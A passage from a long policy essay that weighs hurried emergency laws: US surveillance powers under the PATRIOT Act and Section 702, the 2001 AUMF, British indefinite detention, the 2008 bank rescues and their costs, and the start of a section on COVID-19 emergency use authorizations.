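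The court did limit how analysts could search the records. They needed a reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, and could then look at its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number has 75 new contacts, a single search reaches more than 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75). For a time, the government didn't follow even these loose limits. In 2009 it admitted to the court that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on an automatic alert list had met the reasonable-suspicion standard.

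The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported on the program in January 2014 after reviewing classified material. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the program had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three of the board's five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. Rachel Brand, one of the two dissenters, objected to judging the program by thwarted plots, because it can also help investigators learn quickly that a foreign plot has no U.S. connection. The majority thought this benefit was too small to justify keeping everyone's records.

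A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection, and Congress ended it the next month. Sensenbrenner, who had told the House in 2001 that the urgency was "very, very great", sponsored the new law and said he had never intended such a program. Under it, phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested particular ones. This also worked badly, and in 2018 the agency deleted three years of records because it had received some it had no right to. It stopped the program in early 2019. The oversight board later reported that this version had cost about $100 million and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal, although the FBI could still use it in investigations that had already begun.

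The haste of October 2001 explains only part of this. The decisive step came in secret in 2006, after Congress had debated the law for months and renewed it. A few more weeks in 2001 would not have exposed a legal theory that nobody had yet put forward. But the law's broad wording made the theory possible, and secrecy kept most of the people who might have objected from hearing about it.

### National security letters

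A national security letter is a demand for phone, bank or credit records that the FBI issues without going to a judge. Before 2001 a senior official, usually at headquarters, had to certify that specific facts linked the records to a foreign power or its agent. The PATRIOT Act let the heads of field offices sign the letters and required only that the records be relevant to an investigation. Requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to 39,000 in 2003 and 56,000 in 2004.

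When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to audit the FBI's use of national security letters. Fine's report of March 2007 covered 2003 to 2005, when the FBI made more than 143,000 requests and reported only 26 possible violations to the board that oversees intelligence agencies. His staff read 77 case files containing 293 letters and found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported. The sample came from only four field offices, so it can't give a reliable national rate, but it shows that the FBI's own count was too low.

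Fine also found that a headquarters unit had used at least 739 "exigent letters" to request records on about 3,000 numbers from phone companies. In the letters, the unit cited an emergency and promised that a subpoena was on its way. Often there was no emergency and nobody had requested a subpoena. Congress had already made the ordinary process fast, with no judge involved, but agents still claimed urgency to avoid its remaining requirements.

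Fine mostly blamed poor training, confusion and weak supervision, and did not find that agents had set out to break the law. Agents told him the letters were indispensable. The FBI stopped using exigent letters and tightened its checks but kept the power, which has no expiry date.

### Delayed-notice searches

Police who search a house with a warrant normally have to tell the owner at once. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act let federal judges postpone the notice, so agents could enter secretly and inform the owner weeks later. Some courts had already allowed this, and the Act made it a national rule with no expiry date.

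The federal courts reported 11,129 requests in the 2013 fiscal year, including extensions. Of these, 9,401 (84 percent) concerned drugs and 51 (less than half of one percent) concerned terrorism.

Whether this counts as misuse depends on what one thinks Congress granted. Section 213 never mentioned terrorism, and a judge has to approve each search. Louise Slaughter had warned the House on 12 October 2001 that members could no longer treat the bill as only about terrorism, because its powers would be available in "any criminal case". So, strictly speaking, the government did not repurpose the power. But the Bush administration had presented the bill as an urgent answer to terrorism, and drug investigators did not need the power quickly. Section 213 looks much like one of Chilcot's back-pocket items, since Congress had dropped a similar rule from a methamphetamine bill a year earlier.

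### How the force authorization grew

The AUMF allowed force against those who "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the September 11 attacks and those who sheltered them. The White House had asked for authority against all future terrorism, but Congress refused. Goldsmith (2026) points out in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* that many members believed they were voting for force only against groups with a real connection to 9/11.

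The authorization was the first to cover "organizations" and "persons" rather than only nations, according to Grimmett, but it did not name any. Government lawyers read it as including "associated forces", meaning groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States, although that phrase does not appear in the text. Judges accepted versions of this reading in cases about Guantánamo Bay prisoners, and Congress wrote it into a law on detention in 2011.

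The AUMF was harder to apply to the Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. Al-Qaeda publicly disowned the group in February 2014, and the two were soon fighting each other in Syria. Barack Obama's administration nevertheless relied on the AUMF to bomb the Islamic State later that year, arguing that the group had fought Americans since its al-Qaeda days and that a quarrel among terrorists did not end the president's authority. *Obama's AUMF Legacy* (Bradley and Goldsmith, 2017) also lists al-Qaeda affiliates that had sprung up in Yemen, Syria and Somalia. By 2021, presidents had cited the AUMF for operations in at least 22 countries, a Brown University figure that *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026) repeats. Bush's lawyers had also cited it to justify electronic surveillance without the secret court's approval.

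The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed in three days, gave the president clear authority to attack al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power within three months of the vote, and al-Qaeda never repeated an attack on the scale of 9/11. But the Taliban returned to power in 2021, and the resolution has been the legal basis for a quarter of a century of fighting.

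Scholars disagree about how much Congress is to blame. Vladeck (2024), a law professor, sees "a rather stunning drift of war powers" to the executive and says Congress acquiesced by leaving the text unchanged. Goldsmith thinks Congress quietly approved and managed the conflict by other means. The two views overlap, since on either account Congress hardly ever had to vote on a new enemy or a new country.

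As of September 2026, the AUMF is still in force. Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 Iraq war authorizations in December 2025, but a bill from Pramila Jayapal and Thomas Massie to repeal the 2001 authorization has not advanced. The government has recently used it to justify detention at Guantánamo and strikes on the Islamic State in Nigeria. Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, argues that successive administrations have stretched it beyond any reasonable reading. Repeal might change less than Dixon hopes. Goldsmith observes that presidents have developed theories under which the Constitution lets them use force without congressional approval, and Bomboy notes that the president has not cited the AUMF for the military action against Iran.

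### Indefinite detention in Britain

The British government introduced its Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Bill on 12 November 2001, and it became law on 14 December. The Act had 129 sections, some of which had little to do with terrorism, such as those on bribery abroad. The government later used the Act's asset-freezing powers against an Icelandic bank.

Part 4 was the most controversial. A European court ruling in 1996 had barred Britain from deporting anyone to a country where they faced a real risk of torture. The government said this left it with foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport, and could not prosecute because some of the evidence was secret or would not stand up in court. Part 4 let the home secretary detain them without trial for as long as that remained the case. Britain had to suspend part of its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, which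 countries may do only in a public emergency threatening the life of the nation. No other European country did this after 9/11.

The government held sixteen people under Part 4, most of them in high-security prisons. They could appeal to a special commission, but neither they nor their own lawyers could see the secret evidence. They were free to leave Britain, and two did.

That last detail helped to undo the policy, since it made little sense to let these men fly to France or Morocco if they were too dangerous to be at large. In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled eight to one that Part 4 was incompatible with the Convention. Most of them accepted the government's view that there was an emergency, but concluded that detaining only foreigners was not a sensible response to it, because British citizens could pose the same threat and the government left them free.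 Lord Hoffmann went further and denied that terrorism threatened the life of the nation.

A committee of senior politicians had called on the government a year earlier to replace Part 4 urgently, partly for the same reason. The London bombings of July 2005 supported the point. Three of the four suicide bombers, who killed 52 people, had been born in Britain.

British courts can declare a statute incompatible with the Convention but cannot strike it down, so the ruling did not by itself free the detainees. They stayed in detention until March 2005, when Part 4 was about to expire. The government had ignored the committee's advice for over a year, and it again told Parliament that there was no time. Parliament passed the replacement in 17 days, ending with a sitting of about 30 hours.

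The new law let ministers impose control orders on both Britons and foreigners, with curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors and phones. The government used them on 52 people in six years, and several absconded. In 2011 Parliament replaced them with a somewhat milder system, which it made stricter again in 2021. Every version was less severe than detention but also applied to Britons, whom Part 4 had not covered.

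### The case for the defence

The best argument for the PATRIOT Act concerns "the wall", a set of rules and habits that separated FBI intelligence agents from criminal investigators. In August 2001 an agent in New York asked to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who would help hijack a plane two weeks later. Colleagues refused because the agent worked on a criminal case. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found in 2004 that those colleagues had misread the rules and the agent could have taken part.

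The Act removed most of the legal grounds for such refusals. The commission judged the Act's information-sharing provisions beneficial on balance, and few of its critics want the wall back. A special appeals court ruled in 2002 that the original surveillance law had never required the wall, so arguably no statute was needed to correct the misreading. But officials had worked under it for years, and clearer guidance from the Justice Department had not fixed the problem, so an explicit law probably did more than another memo would have.

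Cockpit doors are an even better example, though they were not part of the PATRIOT Act. Aviation regulators let airlines fit temporary bars in October 2001. In January 2002 they set a permanent standard without the usual prior comment period and gave airlines until April 2003 to comply. The measure was narrow, and it blocked the method the hijackers had used. The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller estimated in 2008 that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, against $180 million for armed air marshals. Those figures rest on guesses about how much each measure reduces the risk, but the guesses would have to be badly wrong to reverse the ranking. The doors also created a danger that few people considered in 2002. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain, killing 150 people.

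Defenders of surveillance struggle to show what it prevents, because a plot that never starts leaves no record, and neither does a plotter who stops using the phone. But officials damaged their case by overstating it. In 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or activities. Under questioning in the Senate, he accepted that the phone records had been critical in only one or two. The New America Foundation, a think tank, examined the cases of 225 people accused of terrorism offenses since 2001 and found that the phone records had helped start at most 1.8 percent of the investigations. Informants, tips and ordinary police work had started far more.

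The absence of a second 9/11 does little to show whether the PATRIOT Act worked. Other possible explanations include reinforced cockpit doors, the war on al-Qaeda, and resistance from passengers, who began fighting back on the fourth plane that same morning.

### Section 702 and its lapse in 2026

After the warrantless surveillance that Bush ordered in 2001 became public, Congress responded with a temporary law in 2007, which it replaced in 2008 with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the secret court their rules each year for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. If the court approves, the agencies can require American phone and internet companies to help them monitor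 foreigners abroad, without a separate order for each target.

Six months after the oversight board dismissed the phone records program, it reported in July 2014 that Section 702 had first alerted the agencies to unknown terrorists or plots in about thirty cases. The board's findings probably differed mainly because analysts using Section 702 pick particular foreign targets, whereas the phone program gathered everyone's records in the hope of finding a few relevant ones. Congress had also debated Section 702 for much longer than the PATRIOT Act, but that probably mattered less.

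Most of the argument over Section 702 is about Americans. When a target abroad writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search for it later without a warrant. Court opinions released in 2023 described improper searches on protesters and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) reports that Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, but that supporters and critics still disagree about what the figures on its use show. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) puts the FBI's searches for Americans' data at 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, and the number of foreign targets in 2025 at about 350,000.

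Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. After attempts to extend it by five years and by 18 months failed, Congress extended it by ten days, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported a second extension, of 45 days. An attempt at a third extension failed, and the law lapsed on 12 June.

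The surveillance continued after the statute lapsed because the secret court had approved a new set of rules on 17 March. By law, such approvals last their full year even if the statute expires, as the Brennan Center (2026), which campaigns for a warrant requirement, stressed before the lapse. The lapse would therefore have little effect for nine months, although officials had presented the deadline as an abrupt cutoff.

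In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay put lives at risk. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to restore it before the newly elected Congress takes office. One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) presents a letter from 27 groups opposing this plan, arguing that it would avoid an open debate on warrants. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the bill.

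If Congress does nothing by 17 March 2027, the agencies will generally have to show the secret court probable cause for each target. Two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration in June to prepare for a lapse and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing the surveillance without Congress.

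## Did the 2008 bank rescues work, and did they need such wide discretion?

Congress had set the deadlines for Section 702 and could move them, but in a bank run depositors and lenders set the deadline, which may be hours away. The US government faced several runs in 2008 and stopped most of them with two powers, one dating from 1932 and one that Congress granted that October. The older power had to work overnight. Congress spent two weeks on the newer one and wrote a better law than the Treasury had asked for.

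### Why hours matter in a bank run

Banks promise depositors their money on demand but lend it out for years. Posner and Vermeule explain in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* that a bank can therefore collapse merely because people expect it to. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 and has $10 in cash and $90 in loans. Borrowers will eventually repay the loans in full, so all the depositors get their money if they stay calm. But the loans would bring only $70 in a quick sale, so if everyone withdraws at once, the bank can raise only $80 and the last fifth of depositors get nothing. Anyone who thinks the others may run therefore has reason to withdraw first. A lender with enough money can stop the run by promising to cover every withdrawal, but it has to do so before the bank has sold its loans at a loss.

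Deposit insurance had mostly ended runs by ordinary savers. In 2008 the runs came from professional investors who lent to financial firms for a night or a week at a time. Ready funds at Bear Stearns, an investment bank, fell from about $18 billion on Monday 10 March to about $2 billion on Thursday night.

### The Federal Reserve's 1932 power

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, normally lends to banks, and Bear Stearns was a securities firm. But Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed lend more widely in "unusual and exigent circumstances". According to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, Congress added the section in July 1932 for creditworthy borrowers who could not get enough credit elsewhere. The Fed made only 123 such loans in the next four years, worth about $1.5 million in all. In 1991 Congress loosened the collateral rules, which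 made it practical to lend to securities firms, but the Fed did not use the section again until 2008.

The legal condition for emergency lending was loose, since the Fed itself decided whether circumstances were exigent. The main check was that five members of its board had to agree. On the morning of Friday 14 March, only four could vote because the fifth was flying home from Finland, so they used an exception that Congress had created after 9/11. Their loan kept Bear Stearns in business until the weekend, when JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it. The Fed lent $29 billion to support the purchase (Fettig 2008, *The History of a Powerful Paragraph*). It had recovered the full amount, with interest, by 2012.

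Six months later, Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, found no buyer. The Fed said it could not legally lend to Lehman because the bank lacked good enough collateral, a claim some economists dispute. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The next day the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold banks protection against mortgage losses. In return it demanded interest of more than 11 percent and a 79.9 percent stake, and it gave AIG's directors one evening to accept.

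These were real deadlines, and no legislature could have met them. The Fed did skip any outside review of the terms.

### The Treasury's bill and what Congress did to it

The Fed could lend, but it could not absorb large losses for the whole banking system. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a bill of about three pages, the *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008). The Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy mortgages, and securities based on them, on whatever terms the secretary chose. His decisions would be "non-reviewable" by any court or agency.

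Critics in both parties called it a blank check. Negotiators spent the next week rewriting it, but on 29 September the House rejected their version by 228 votes to 205. Members who voted no mostly cited public opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House rejects historic rescue as markets take a record dive*. President George W. Bush signed an amended version, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, four days later.

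The Act's safeguards were already in the rejected bill, so the rejection did not produce them. The House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Senate Amendment to the Bill (H.R. 3997)* (2008) prints the rejected text.

| | Treasury draft, 20 September | Bill the House rejected, 29 September | Act, 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $700 billion at once | $250 billion, then $100 billion, then $350 billion unless Congress objected | Same |
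| Court review | None | Limited | Same |
| Oversight | Reports to Congress | Also a board, a special inspector general and a congressional panel | Same |
| Executive pay | No limits | Some limits | Same |
| Taxpayers' share in any recovery | None | Rights to buy shares | Same |
| Deposit insurance limit | $100,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 for a time |
| Tax breaks | None | A few | About $150 billion |

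The safeguards therefore came from nine days of bargaining before the vote. The rejection led senators to add what ABC News' *Bailout Bill Basics* (2008) calls "sweeteners" to win over House members. The higher insurance limit gave depositors less reason to withdraw their money, but most of the tax breaks had nothing to do with banks. One exempted makers of children's wooden arrows from a tax. The House then passed the bill by 263 to 171, as CNNMoney's *Bailout becomes law* (2008) reports.

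The Dow Jones share index fell by 777 points on the day of the rejection, and supporters of the bill took this as evidence that delay was harmful. But the index regained much of the loss the next day, then fell by 18 percent in the week after the Act passed. The Treasury paid out its first money under the Act on 28 October, so the four extra days in Congress did not delay any payments. The wait may still have done some harm, because a credible promise of money can calm lenders before any of it arrives.

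Congress could also have started earlier. In April 2008, a month after the rescue of Bear Stearns, two Treasury officials wrote a memo on what to do if the banking system needed rescuing. It favored buying mortgage assets and listed buying shares in banks as an alternative. The Treasury did not ask for the power then because it expected Congress to refuse until a crisis was under way. It was probably right, which weakens the case that legislatures should simply act sooner.

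### From buying assets to buying shares

The Treasury had presented the bill as a plan to buy bad mortgage assets, but it never bought them on a significant scale. On 13 October, Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, called in the heads of nine large banks and got them to agree to sell the government $125 billion of preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend. A month later he announced that he would not buy the mortgage assets.

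The banks' mortgage securities were hard to price. Suppose a bank values its securities at $80, but nobody will pay more than $60. If the government pays $60, the bank has to book a $20 loss and looks weaker. If the government pays $80, it helps the bank but may overpay, and it has to repeat this guess for thousands of different securities. Buying $20 of new shares instead gives the bank capital to absorb the loss immediately, and officials can offer every bank the same terms.

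The Treasury's draft would not have allowed this, because it covered only assets related to mortgages. Congress's version added "any other financial instrument" that the secretary thought necessary for financial stability, once he had consulted the Fed chairman and notified Congress in writing. Posner and Vermeule point out that Congress thereby expanded the power it was supposed to be reining in. So a wide grant of power was useful, but it was wide enough only because Congress rewrote the draft.

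The same wording let the government stretch the law to cover carmakers. In December 2008 the Senate blocked a bill to lend to General Motors and Chrysler. Eight days later Bush lent them money from the bank rescue fund. His lawyers relied on the Act's definition of a "financial institution", which covers "any institution, including, but not limited to" banks and insurers. This is a clear case of repurposing, since the Senate had just declined to grant the money. Pension funds that had lent to Chrysler challenged this use of the fund, but an appeals court held that they had no standing to do so.

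### Did the rescues stop the panic?

The extra interest that banks charged each other for three-month loans, compared with a nearly riskless rate, peaked at about 3.6 percentage points on 10 October 2008 and had fallen below 1 point by early 2009. The timing fits the share purchases, but nobody can cleanly separate their effect from that of the US government's guarantee of new bank debt, which began the same week, or of several European governments' rescues of their own banks.

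Unemployment still reached 10 percent in October 2009. The economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimated in 2015 that it would have peaked at nearly 16 percent without the government's whole response, including its stimulus spending. That estimate comes from an economic model, and such models had not predicted the crisis. Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales measured only how much the financial claims on the largest banks gained in value when the Treasury announced its share purchases. They found a gain of $131 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $25 billion to $47 billion, according to *The financial crisis bailouts* (Lucas, 2019). But most of that gain went to the banks' lenders, so it doesn't measure the benefit to everyone else.

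Lucas says the dominant view among academic economists is that the rescues of critical institutions prevented greater harm, given the alternatives at the time. That seems right, but it applies to the rescues as a group and doesn't establish that each one was needed or that its terms were good.

### Why one estimate of the cost is $31 billion and another $498 billion

The rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), closed in September 2023, when the last investment was paid back. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) puts the total paid out at $444 billion and the net cost at $31 billion.

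| Use of the money | Paid out ($ billion) | Gain or loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Main bank share program | 205 | +16 |
| Extra aid to Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 | +8 |
| AIG | 68 | −15 |
| Carmakers | 80 | −12 |
| Support for credit markets | 19 | +3 |
| Mortgage relief | 31 | −31 |

In *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (2024), the economist Deborah Lucas puts the cost of the crisis bailouts far higher, at $498 billion. Much of the difference comes from her wider scope, which includes $311 billion for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the government took over under a separate law in September 2008, and $60 billion for a federal mortgage insurer. Her figure for TARP alone, which is the one comparable to $31 billion, is $90 billion.

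The remaining gap arises because the two figures measure TARP at different times. The $31 billion is what the government had lost after all payments were in. The $90 billion is an estimate of what TARP was worth to its recipients when they received it, before anyone knew whether the banks would recover. Suppose the government guarantees a $100 loan that has a one-in-five chance of losing half its value. The expected loss is $10. A private insurer would charge more, perhaps $15, because the loss would come in a slump, when money is hardest to spare. If the borrower then repays, the guarantee has cost no cash, but the government still gave away something worth $15.

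Lucas built the TARP figure from early valuations. By the end of 2008 the Treasury had paid out $248 billion, and the budget office estimated that the shares and other rights the Treasury had received were worth $64 billion less, a shortfall of about 26 percent. She assumed that another $100 billion would follow at the same rate, for a total shortfall of $90 billion. A second estimate supports hers. A valuation firm hired by the congressional panel that the Act created put the early shortfall at $78 billion. The shortfall varied widely from bank to bank, because strong and weak banks got much the same terms. Citigroup received a subsidy of $9.5 billion on its first $25 billion, while U.S. Bancorp received only $0.3 billion on $6.6 billion.

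The choice of method matters even more for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On a cash basis, the government had made a "profit" of $58 billion on the two companies by 2014, but they account for $311 billion of the cost Lucas estimates.

Lucas's method is better for judging a hurried decision, because the people who made it could not know how things would turn out. The Congressional Budget Office notes that the final cost was near the low end of the range it had anticipated. A government that treats $31 billion as the normal price of such a rescue will be too willing to repeat it. Even so, the $498 billion does not measure waste, because a subsidy is mostly a transfer from taxpayers to creditors.

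### The weak record on mortgages

Congress had told the Treasury to "maximize assistance for homeowners", but it set no targets and left the methods to the secretary. While Paulson was in charge, the Treasury spent none of the fund on mortgage relief. Congress still had some leverage because the money came in installments. In January 2009 the incoming Obama administration promised to put at least $50 billion into preventing foreclosures so that senators would not block the last $350 billion.

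The Treasury announced a $50 billion plan and eventually spent $31.4 billion of it. The main program was meant to lower monthly payments for three to four million households but produced fewer than two million lasting changes to loans. It depended on mortgage servicers, the companies that collect the payments. Servicers joined voluntarily, lacked the staff for the work and often lost people's documents. The special inspector general found in 2015 that they had turned down about 70 percent of applicants.

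Wide discretion helped the banks much more than it helped homeowners, because the Treasury could put capital into nine banks with nine signatures, while changing millions of loans required an organization that did not exist in 2009. Discretion also let the Treasury decide which of the Act's stated purposes to pursue first.

### The moral hazard objection

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. If banks expect a rescue, they will keep the profits from risky loans and leave taxpayers with the losses. The rescue of Bear Stearns may also have encouraged Lehman's lenders to wait for a similar rescue.

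The usual defense of the rescues is that a big bank's failure hurts many people who had no part in its decisions, as the panic after Lehman showed. Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also lost nearly everything, and AIG's lost most of their company. But this defense is weaker for creditors, who could restrain a reckless bank by charging it more to borrow. Lucas concludes that unsecured creditors were the biggest direct winners from the rescues.

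Haste made this worse in at least one case. In November 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged to close out AIG's contracts with 16 banks. It asked the largest of them to accept a discount, made almost no progress in a few days, and paid all 16 in full, about $62 billion in total. The special inspector general later criticized it for giving up so easily. The New York Fed answered that it could not credibly threaten a bankruptcy it had just spent $85 billion to avoid. Its position was weak, but the government had controlled AIG for two months by then, so this was not an overnight decision.

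The best remedy for moral hazard is to make banks pay for their protection beforehand, through insurance premiums and rules that make them hold more capital. Neither has to be done during the panic. Lucas also argues that rules strict enough to rule out bailouts entirely could cost more than they save. The argument draws on a 2006 estimate by Lucas and a colleague, which put the cost of the implicit guarantee of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at only about $8 billion over ten years because a collapse then looked unlikely. That estimate now looks much too low, but the argument is still sensible.

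### Was it legal?

Hank Greenberg, who used to run AIG, controlled Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders. In 2011 Starr sued the government for at least $25 billion over the AIG shares the government had taken. Starr argued that Section 13(3) allows the Fed to lend and charge interest but contains nothing about taking over the borrower.

In June 2015 the trial judge agreed that the takeover was illegal, but he awarded no damages because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. Both sides appealed, and in 2017 a higher court threw out the finding of illegality, ruling that only AIG could bring the claim and its board had decided not to. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018, so nearly ten years after the takeover, the courts had not settled whether it was lawful.

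The case forced Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Fed chairman at the time, to testify, and the trial drew attention to an internal manual on the New York Fed's emergency powers. Kuvvet argues that the Fed should publish this manual so that Congress can object to doubtful readings of the law before the next crisis.

The Treasury made the most daring legal argument of 2008 in response to a run on money market funds, which many people considered as safe as bank accounts. Investors began to pull out of the funds after Lehman failed. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed them with up to $50 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in 1934 to manage the value of the dollar. The Treasury argued that a collapse of the American economy would affect the dollar. The run stopped. The guarantee earned about $1.2 billion in fees and paid out nothing. Two weeks later, Congress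 banned any repeat in the rescue Act, then suspended the ban in 2020.

In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, the political scientist Philip Wallach says he began his research thinking that officials had made a mockery of the law, but the research largely changed his mind. He now thinks legality is only one source of legitimacy. People may also accept an action because it was plainly necessary, because they trust their leaders, or because they can hold those leaders to account in other ways.

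Wallach does not excuse all of the government's "adhocracy," his word for a response made up case by case, with no stated principle for who gets saved. He finds it understandable in March 2008, when even the former Fed chairman Paul Volcker said that the Fed had gone to "the very edge" of its powers. It was harder to excuse in September and harder still in 2009, when the government cited the emergency to rush General Motors and Chrysler through bankruptcy. The need for speed should therefore be judged at each stage. Having no time is a good reason to improvise at first, but officials who are still improvising a year later have had time to ask for a law.

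Law professor David Zaring reviewed Wallach's book in "Crisis Lawyering," published in The New Rambler. He likes its attention to legal detail but complains that it avoids judging the hardest cases, such as the loans to carmakers. He also doubts that anyone could apply its list of factors to a new crisis. Both criticisms seem fair. Zaring agrees with Wallach that law constrained officials in 2008, and the record supports them. Officials kept searching for statutes that might fit, and when they found none, they went to Congress.

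### Dodd-Frank and the next two crises

Most of the new powers ended. The authority to buy troubled assets lasted up to two years, and the Treasury let it expire in October 2010 (Webel 2012, *Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP)*). The big exception was the government's control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which began as a temporary measure and was still in place when Lucas wrote in 2024.

Section 13(3) was permanent, so Congress narrowed it. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, passed nearly two years after the AIG rescue, addressed objections to the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG. Emergency lending must now be open to a broad group of borrowers and not designed for a single firm. The Treasury secretary must approve it, borrowers must be solvent, and the rules on collateral and disclosure are stricter (Federal Reserve, 2024). Under the Fed's 2015 rule, a program counts as broad if at least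 five firms could use it.

Some members of Congress thought Dodd-Frank's limits on the Fed were too weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) quotes Jeb Hensarling, a former chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, as saying that the act "tried but failed" to rein in the Fed. The House twice passed bills with tighter limits, but neither became law. Janet Yellen, then the Fed chair, objected that the bills would in effect repeal the Fed's remaining power to act in a crisis.

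The limits did not stop the Fed from acting fast in March 2020, when the pandemic froze credit markets. It opened its first emergency program within a week of the worst market falls and later used its emergency power to support corporate bonds, city governments and mid-sized businesses. It also financed banks making pandemic relief loans to small firms. On 23 March it announced that it would buy corporate bonds. Companies' borrowing costs began to fall long before its first purchases in May, so most of the benefit came from the announcement.

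The Fed's 2020 programs were broad, as Dodd-Frank requires, but they reached far more of the economy than its 2008 loans did. Dodd-Frank prevents the Fed from picking one firm to save but does much less to limit which markets it can support. Congress encouraged the expansion by providing $454 billion to cover possible losses, and at the end of 2020 it shut down the programs that depended on this money.

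The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 was faster than any in 2008. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. The government announced its response that weekend. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Term Funding Program (BTFP) and Other Federal Reserve Support to Banking* (2023) describes the Fed's part, a new lending program under Section 13(3). Eligible banks could borrow for up to a year against government bonds and similar assets. The Fed accepted these at face value, although many were worth much less, so the program contained a subsidy despite the stricter rules on collateral.

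Under the new limits, the Fed could not have set up a special loan for Silicon Valley Bank alone. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had a separate emergency power to protect all the depositors of a failed bank, including those with more than the insured $250,000. To use it, the corporation needed the agreement of two-thirds of its own board, two-thirds of the Fed's board and the Treasury secretary. They all agreed within three days, and the corporation later charged other banks for the cost. The Fed's program stopped making loans on 11 March 2024, when its one-year term ended.

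## When did faster approval of COVID-19 tests, drugs and vaccines work?

The Federal Reserve could see within days whether its loans had stopped a run, but doctors treating COVID-19 could not tell so quickly whether a drug worked. Most patients recovered whatever they took, so a useless drug could appear effective. Testing a drug reliably requires comparing large groups of patients who did and did not get it, which takes time.

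In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the same emergency power to allow early use of tests, drugs and vaccines, with very different results. It worked best for vaccines, where the government risked a lot of money but still required large trials.

### Emergency use authorization

Congress created the FDA's emergency use power after 9/11. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets out the steps for using it. A cabinet secretary, usually the secretary of health and human services, first determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The health secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency use, after which the FDA can authorize individual products. Health secretary Alex Azar made the declaration for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020.

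The FDA can issue an emergency authorization only if the disease is serious or life-threatening and no adequate, approved alternative is available. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. Full approval requires substantial evidence that the product works, normally from well-controlled trials. An emergency authorization ends when the declaration that permitted it ends, or earlier if the FDA revokes it.

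The FDA can ask for much more evidence than the minimum standard, "may be effective," requires. In 2020 it asked for far more evidence on vaccines than on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug.

### How the declaration slowed testing

American hospital and university laboratories had long made tests for their own use without asking the FDA, under a separate law on laboratory quality. After Azar's declaration, the FDA expected them to get an emergency authorization first. *Deadly Delay* (Evans and Clayton, 2020) describes a Seattle research laboratory that was ready to test swabs from a flu study, but officials told it to stop on 16 February. AAMC's *Coronavirus testing* reports that laboratories at Stanford and the universities of Washington and North Carolina also had tests by mid to late February but no quick way to use them on patients.

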